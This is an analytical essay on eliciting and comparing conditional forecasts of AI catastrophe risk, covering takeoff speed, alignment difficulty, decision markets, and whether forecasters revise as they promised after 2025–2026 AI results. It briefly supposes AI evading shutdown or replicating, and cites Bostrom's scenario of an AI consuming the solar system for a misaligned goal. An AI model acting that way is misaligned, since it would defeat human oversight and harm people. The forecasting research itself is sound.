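Dafoe and colleagues recommend choosing beliefs that the condition is likely to change, that matter to the final answer, and that are about something the condition could not itself affect. "How hard is the alignment problem?" meets all three criteria, but "Will alignment be solved before superhuman AI arrives?" fails the last one.

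These answers would show that Nadia's view of alignment had changed, but not how much the change affected her risk estimate. Her 0.34 for a slow takeoff could be a weighted average of 0.7 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy, or of 0.4 and 0.3. Using her overall probability of 0.6 that alignment is hard, the all-else-equal answer would be 0.46 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

### Joint conditions

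To tell these cases apart, the interviewer has to ask about takeoff and alignment together. Suppose another forecaster, Piotr, shares Nadia's 0.5 probability of slow takeoff and her risk estimates for all four combinations. If alignment is hard, they both put the risk at 0.7 with slow takeoff and 0.9 with fast takeoff. If alignment is easy, they put it at 0.1 with slow takeoff and 0.3 with fast takeoff.

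| | Nadia | Piotr |
|---|---|---|
| P(hard\|slow) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| P(hard\|fast) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| P(U\|slow) | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| P(U\|fast) | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| P(U) | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Piotr's conditional risks are 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16 and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48. He and Nadia are 0.24 apart overall, 0.18 apart if they suppose a slow takeoff, and 0.30 apart if they suppose a fast one. A researcher who asked only about takeoff would conclude that they agree about its speed but disagree about how dangerous each kind of takeoff is.

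The gap disappears once the question also fixes how hard alignment is. Nadia's overall probability that alignment is hard is 0.6, and Piotr's is 0.2. Hard alignment adds 0.6 to the risk at either speed, so this difference of 0.4 accounts for the entire gap of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The joint answers also show that, all else equal, a fast takeoff adds 0.20 to the risk for both Nadia and Piotr. It seems to add more, 0.44 for Nadia and 0.32 for Piotr, because each also treats it as evidence of other things that affect the risk, and they disagree about what it is evidence of.

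The drawback is that each added yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations. Five beliefs make 32, and ten make 1,024. At ten minutes each, 1,024 combinations would take about 170 hours, more than twice as long as the median skeptic spent on the whole 2023 project. Most would also be too improbable or strange for anyone to judge well. Superforecasters completed trees of four events, or sixteen combinations, for McCaslin and colleagues, and that is probably close to the practical limit.

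An interviewer can use fewer joint conditions by first asking for several background beliefs under each branch, then fixing only those that changed a lot. But this will miss any important belief the interviewer did not think to ask about. If Nadia and Piotr had still disagreed after the question fixed both takeoff and alignment, the cause would have been some other belief or a different understanding of "hard".

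### Comparing and swapping whole models

The most ambitious option is to write down each person's whole model of the risk and swap parts between the two models. Replacing Nadia's two probabilities of hard alignment with Piotr's lowers her total risk estimate from 0.56 to 0.32, but replacing only her probability of slow takeoff with Piotr's leaves it unchanged.

Hickman and Agrawal propose building such models from conditional forecasts. The expert names an event that would affect U, estimates its probability, and forecasts U both if the event happens and if it doesn't. The expert then does the same for the events that would affect that one, and so on, until the answers form a network. Two people can compare networks to see which events matter most to each of them and whether one omits an event the other considers important. One person can also put their own probabilities into the other's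 network to see what probability of U results.

People's networks may have different parts. Hickman and Agrawal give the example of Arjun, who thinks in terms of general "institutional competence", and Bernice, who judges separately how well a government would handle each crisis. Two questions that are nearly redundant for Arjun can both be essential for Bernice. Hickman and Agrawal therefore suggest that each person forecast on the other's tree, rather than both using one imposed by a researcher. This matters for AI risk because, according to *Why They Disagree* (2025), optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly in the causal mechanisms they expect and in their forecasts. Exchanging numbers within one shared model could hide a disagreement about mechanisms.

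There is little evidence for the proposal. Hickman and Agrawal tried part of it at a 2023 forecasting conference, where half the room suggested cruxes for difficult questions and the other half judged those cruxes by making forecasts. The judges found cruxes from a specially trained GPT-3.5 more informative on average than those from people. The test was very small and did not examine whether comparing networks helps two people understand their disagreement.

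Forecasters have tried swapping inputs in simpler models. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put forecasts from the 2022 tournament into a model of AI timelines by the research organisation Epoch. Expected growth in spending accounted for the largest part of the difference from Epoch's own results, followed by the rate of improvement in algorithms. But Epoch had used research published after the tournament closed, so the swap could not separate differences in judgment from differences in information.

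The best example for takeoff speed is the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its creators each ran it with their own estimates, and readers can enter theirs on a website. With Eli Lifland's estimates, it gives a 43% chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of AI that can do all of a company's coding. Lifland's own probability was 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. Someone who adopted all of his estimates for the model would therefore still not share his view of takeoff.

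Building a shared model takes a lot of expert time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes that experts see the full model and each estimate every number independently, with written reasons. They then discuss their largest disagreements and may revise their estimates, but do not have to agree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that suitable experts are scarce and expensive, and discusses using language models to simulate them. Some simulated estimates correlate highly with those of human experts, though other work has found them unreliable in some respects. Matching the average expert would not be enough here, because the simulation would need to reproduce why two particular experts disagree.

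### Rewarding honest answers

Researchers usually encourage careful forecasts with a proper scoring rule, such as the log score, which gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe. Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs, so someone who gives a fast takeoff a 2% chance has one fiftieth of the usual incentive to think about P(U|fast). With five yes-or-no conditions, there are 32 answers, one for each combination, and 31 of them will never receive a score. An all-else-equal answer may never receive one, because the event that settles takeoff speed will usually change other things too.

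Bets on U would have to be settled another way, and economists have proposed markets that settle without anyone checking the outcome. But according to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), traders in these markets answer honestly only if they have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. That assumption is doubtful for skeptics and concerned experts, who remained far apart after eight weeks of sharing arguments.

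Honest forecasts are harder to reward when someone will act on them. Suppose a government will sign an AI treaty only if forecasters say it would reduce the risk. Forecasters can then influence which of their answers the researcher scores. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarizes proofs that ordinary scoring rules fail here. Honest reporting is again the best strategy if the decision-maker chooses at random, with some chance for every option, and adjusts the scores to compensate. For example, if an option with a 5% chance of being chosen was chosen, the score for that forecast would count twenty times as much. However, a government is unlikely to decide on a treaty at random to get better forecasts.

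### The dispute over decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that organisations should use conditional markets to make decisions. A company might run one market on its share price if it fires its chief executive and another on the price if it does not. It would then choose the option with the higher price and refund the bets in the other market. Hanson calls using such markets to govern "futarchy".

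The blogger Dynomight objected in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025) that these prices estimate P(A|B), while a decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)). Suppose Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but traders have heard that the chair of its board may secretly want to ruin him. If the chair fires Musk, the rumour is probably true, and the chair may then damage the company too. Traders would therefore expect a lower share price if Musk is fired, even though firing him would itself help.

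Basing the decision on market prices does not necessarily solve this, as Dynomight showed with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Someone will flip whichever coin has the higher market price, pay a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders may discover the truth about coin B before the market closes. If it always lands heads, they will raise its price and it will be flipped. If it always lands tails, they will lower its price and bets on it will be refunded. Buying coin B at 90 cents therefore offers a 59% chance of gaining ten cents and almost no chance of a loss. Dynomight also argued that no other payout rule can make traders always bid their true beliefs when some bets are cancelled.

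Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this market, with the truth about coin B coming out a day before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of coin B rose to about 90%. The article accepts the result but calls the set-up artificial, like a gerrymandered election, because real traders never know the odds so exactly or when the answer will come out. It adds that traders have little reason to correct a conditional price when their money could earn interest elsewhere and their bet has a good chance of being cancelled.

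Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that both this market and a variant with random timing would produce badly biased prices. He attributed the bias to new information that appears after traders set a price but before someone decides. To avoid this, he proposed announcing decisions just before making them and letting people with inside information trade. If the decision date is uncertain, the organisation can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

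Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information the prices do not reflect. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals the market would have approved. That should give good estimates of what happens when a proposal is not adopted, though he concedes that estimates of what happens when one is adopted could still be biased. A reader asked whether traders would have to bet specifically on the random rejections for this to work.

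Dynomight and Hanson therefore agree that these prices can mislead, but disagree about how easily an organisation can prevent it. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided that people treat the results like any other observational statistics. Hanson's remedies need a decision-maker who can control when and how the choice is made. They could help with a treaty, if traders could bet on an outcome nearer than extinction, but not with takeoff speed, which will depend on many companies, governments and technical discoveries. A market conditional on slow takeoff would at best give an all-things-considered estimate.

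### A protocol for asking about takeoff

An interviewer with about an hour could use the following procedure, which combines the cheaper options with one joint condition.

1. Define U, its deadline and slow takeoff, and count every other case as "not slow". Ask for P(U) and P(slow).
2. Ask the respondent to describe how a slow takeoff might come about and what the world would look like. Do the same for "not slow".
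3. Ask for the risk under each branch, using the all-things-considered wording. Check that the weighted average equals P(U), and let the respondent correct whichever number seems wrong.
4. Ask how likely alignment is to be hard, overall and under each branch, with "hard" describing the problem itself. Repeat this for any other belief that featured in the descriptions.
5. For the belief that changed most, ask for the risk in all four combinations.
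6. Calculate the all-else-equal answer from those combinations, instead of asking the respondent to ignore what a slow takeoff would be evidence of.
7. If two people are being compared, exchange one set of numbers at a time and see how much of the gap closes.

With one background belief, this requires eleven numbers. Four of them can be calculated from the other seven, so they serve as checks. For example, if Nadia gives 0.46 for a slow takeoff but her later answers imply 0.34, she probably held everything else fixed despite the instructions.

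An answer is not usable for explaining a disagreement if any of the following is true:

- The respondent gives slow takeoff a probability of zero, or cannot describe how it could happen.
- The numbers contradict each other, and the respondent does not know which to change.
- The reasons include something that the condition rules out, such as a sudden jump in ability during a slow takeoff.
- The respondent makes the same adjustment to P(U) for very different conditions.
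- The two people describe different causes of a slow takeoff, and their estimates change when the interviewer specifies one cause for both.
- A small change in wording moves the estimate by as much as the disagreement it is supposed to explain.

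## Whether people revise as they said they would

A forecaster might give U a 20% chance now, but 40% if evaluators find that AI can evade shutdown. If evaluators do find this, researchers can ask the forecaster again and check whether the forecast has risen to 40%. Hardly anyone has done this kind of check, although some of the events used in conditional forecasts have now happened.

### Expected revisions cancel out

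One check requires no waiting. By the law of total probability, a person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

P(U) now = expected value of P(U) later

Expected rises and falls must therefore cancel out. Yael, from the 2023 study, saw a 31.5% chance of a finding that would raise their estimate by 7.6 percentage points, and a 68.5% chance of no such finding, which would lower it by 3.5. Multiplying each change by its probability gives an expected rise and an expected fall of about 2.4 points each.

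The skeptic who saw a 50% chance of revising within seven years, almost certainly upwards, broke this rule. If an estimate has a 50% chance of rising and otherwise stays the same, its average future value is higher than today's figure. The skeptic's tenfold increase would be the right amount if the estimate had a 50% chance of rising to 19 times the old figure and otherwise stayed the same, since the average of 1 and 19 is 10.

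The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called a version of this rule the reflection principle. The rule has exceptions. For example, someone who expects to panic should not adopt the panicked estimate in advance, because the change would not come from evidence.

The rule also allows a long run of revisions in one direction. Suppose Yael thinks the finding is equally likely to come at any time before the deadline. If it has not come by the halfway point, the chance that it will come has fallen to about 19%, and Yael's estimate of U should have fallen from 22.9% to 21.5%. Yael can expect more small falls, which balance the remaining chance of a jump to 30.5%.

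### Revisions during the 2023 study

The 2023 study ended before any of the crux questions had an answer, so participants had no chance to revise as promised during the project. But some estimates changed, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the changes fit badly with what the concerned group had said about policy.

The median concerned participant's estimate would be 21% whether or not the US government required companies to test AI systems before deployment. It would be 20% if the government adopted at least four of Muehlhauser's policies, and about 23% if it did not. Yet the three concerned participants who cited policy responses had lowered their estimates by 3 to 30 points. Two of them were reacting to growing public and official attention, a much smaller change than a new law.

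This may be consistent with what they had said, though it looks different, because the median concerned participant already gave Muehlhauser's policies a 65% chance, so their estimate included most of the benefit. The speed at which people started to take AI risk seriously may have been a bigger surprise than a law in 2029 would be. The stated figures are also group medians, so the three participants' own answers may have been different.

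One skeptic revised partly by rereading the question. They went from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that U included a collapse before 2100 that led to extinction much later, and partly in reaction to the worries of AI developers. While preparing for a call, they worked out that the economic collapse in the definition would mean the death of at least 85% of the population, and went down to 0.2%. They also had second thoughts about whether a military AI race would add to the risk. Someone who saw only the three numbers could easily mistake both changes for responses to news about AI.

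### A crux question that has come due

One of the study's 37 questions now has an answer. It was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving either the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. An AI would count as responsible if researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that people had identified the key pieces of the solution by prompting it.

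AI did this twice in 2026. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about fluid flow, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis is both a Millennium problem and part of Hilbert's eighth problem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. Two independent groups confirmed the proof by computer within a day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

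The answer is clearly yes, more than three years early, though Open Philanthropy's researchers would still have to give the formal verdict. Mathematicians are also checking a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis that its author wrote without AI, but the Navier–Stokes result is enough for a yes even if that proof is correct.

The skeptics forecast this question better than the concerned group, with a median of 20% against 10%. But neither group expected the answer to change its estimate of the risk much. The median concerned participant's estimate of U would be 20% after a yes and 23.75% after a no, and the median skeptic's would be 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. If the participants revised as they said they would, AI's success with these problems has made the concerned group slightly less worried and hardly affected the skeptics.

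Nobody appears to have asked them. Other people who worry about AI reacted very differently. Understanding AI quotes Yudkowsky as calling the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", one that people had named in advance. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did use the hypothesis in a scenario about a badly chosen goal, in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to find a proof, but it gave no figure for how much more worried anyone should be after a proof. Understanding AI also suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

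A concerned participant who has become much more worried since the proof may still have revised as they said they would. Suppose that in 2023 they imagined two ways the answer could turn out to be yes. They gave a 90% chance to a specialized system solving one problem late in the decade, which would put their estimate of the risk at 18%, and a 10% chance to a general-purpose model solving two problems in 2026, which would put it at 38%. Their answer to the conditional question was therefore 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 38% = 20%. They should now be at 38%, because they have learned that the second scenario happened, not just that the answer is yes. A researcher would need to know what such a person had imagined in 2023 to tell whether they revised as stated.

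The early answer also surprised good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed superforecasters in 2026, and they gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Most of the other questions are harder to judge before their deadlines. They usually concern whether something will happen by 2030, so only a "yes" can be confirmed early. The best convergent crux, about replication and shutdown, was expected to bring the groups together mainly through a "no", which nobody can confirm before the end of 2030. Another question was whether AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long and passed its checks, but one proof does not show that AI can do this reliably in ordinary programming.

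Evidence about how a question will resolve should change people's estimates before the question resolves. Christiano, for example, is one of the five alignment researchers in the question about whether at least three would halve their risk estimates. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted him as saying there was a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, so he seems unlikely to halve his estimate soon. Riley's estimate of U would be 15% after a yes and 33.8% after a no. If the quote lowered Riley's probability of a yes from 20% to 10%, Riley should raise the estimate of U from 30% to about 32% now rather than wait until 2030.

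### The Olympiad gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky chose a mathematical test for their disagreement about takeoff. After their 2021 debate, each recorded a probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%.

In early 2022, Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast one, from about 30% to 50%. If he gave gold an 8% chance, then by the rule about expected revisions, failure should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only to (0.30 − 0.08 × 0.50) / 0.92, or about 28%.

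AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, which is one bit of evidence. If the systems had fallen short, the same person would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one.

To check Christiano's promise, we would need to know how likely he thought a hard takeoff was soon after the medal was won. His figures from autumn 2026 come too late. By then he thought it about two thirds likely that AI progress would keep accelerating, and according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he predicted very rapid progress soon and called for a pause. He had moved in the direction he said he would, but he had also seen another year of evidence, and his two-thirds estimate was for continued acceleration, not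 a hard takeoff.

The medal is weak evidence about takeoff. It showed that AI was improving at mathematics faster than Christiano expected, and he had said such a surprise would make him doubt that progress was smooth. But AI could do better in a contest than everyone expected and still take many years to transform the economy.

### Short-term accuracy and views on risk

Participants in the 2022 tournament had also forecast the Olympiad result. The median domain expert expected gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis of the tournament's first results. The 169 participants had answered 172 questions, 38 of which had come due by mid-2025. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI actually achieved. The first three rows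 are standard tests for AI systems.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on competition mathematics (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on academic knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The four results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one if they were independent, but they are far from independent, because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models could explain all four.

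The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no support for placing more trust in the experts' higher estimates of AI risk. Across all 38 questions, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were close to zero. Experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

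These correlations combine questions about AI, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and other subjects, so accuracy about AI in particular could still be linked to views on AI risk. Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, each did better than most individual forecasters. The skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly is therefore a good guide to many questions, but it would have failed badly on the four about AI.

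The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, that would again support the experts' view of AI progress, but it would not show how dangerous the technology is.

Neither the tournament's participants nor the 22 people in the 2023 study appear to have given new risk estimates since these results came in. The institute's 2026 survey used a different panel and covered a different outcome, so it cannot show whether anyone revised their estimates as they said in 2023 they would.

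### The timeline revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Better measurements and the performance of new models explained most of the change. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by the same three authors, reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they were somewhat more confident in them.

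The sharp change came in November, after METR's report on how fast AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029, and now also thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

The rule that expected revisions cancel out applies to probabilities, but median dates can move predictably, so three revisions towards earlier dates in one year don't by themselves break it. For example, someone who gives a 60% chance to 2028 and 40% to 2040 has a median of 2028. Once they learn which date is right, their median will either stay at 2028 or move to 2040, so on average they should expect it to get later.

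A different objection is that the November revision came too late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that anyone who changed their mind a lot because of METR's report must have been wrong before. AI companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate that research was going at least 1.5 times as fast. Someone who could have predicted METR's findings should have revised before reading the report, as the skeptic in 2023 raised their estimate as soon as they noticed it was likely to rise.

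However, a large revision does not by itself prove an earlier mistake. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that occurred. If that acceleration should have raised his probability of an arrival before 2029 from 50% to 90%, the rule requires only that its absence would have lowered the probability to about 48%. The dispute is over whether 4% was reasonable, given what the companies had already said.

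The authors do not appear to have published estimates of U from before and after the revision, so it is unclear whether their estimates of AI risk also moved. Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, but gave no probability. The meaning is also uncertain, because some people use "losing control" to mean extinction while others mean something milder and more gradual, as an OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi remarked.

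Their estimates of U need not have changed much. Lifland already expected this AI around 2030, so moving the date to 2027 adds only three years to the period of danger before 2100. It would raise his estimate mainly by leaving less time to prepare. But the change could greatly increase his worry about the next year, because an event he had expected several years later could now happen within that year.

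Naam, looking at the same period, also thinks it is time to revise, but in the opposite direction. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had predicted. METR's report is hard to use as a shared test because its key evidence is redacted. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

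None of the 37 questions on the 2023 list of cruxes was about how much AI was speeding up AI research, although that estimate did more than any other evidence to change the AI Futures Project's forecasts three years later. Participants had therefore made no checkable promise about how they would respond to it. A list of cruxes needs new questions as the technology changes, and researchers need to ask the same people repeatedly.

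Economists have surveyed professional forecasters regularly since the 1960s. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he hoped to track beliefs about existential risk similarly. The institute could start with the 22 participants from 2023. Before showing them their old answers, it could ask for their current estimates of U, how the mathematical results had affected those estimates, and what else had changed their minds.
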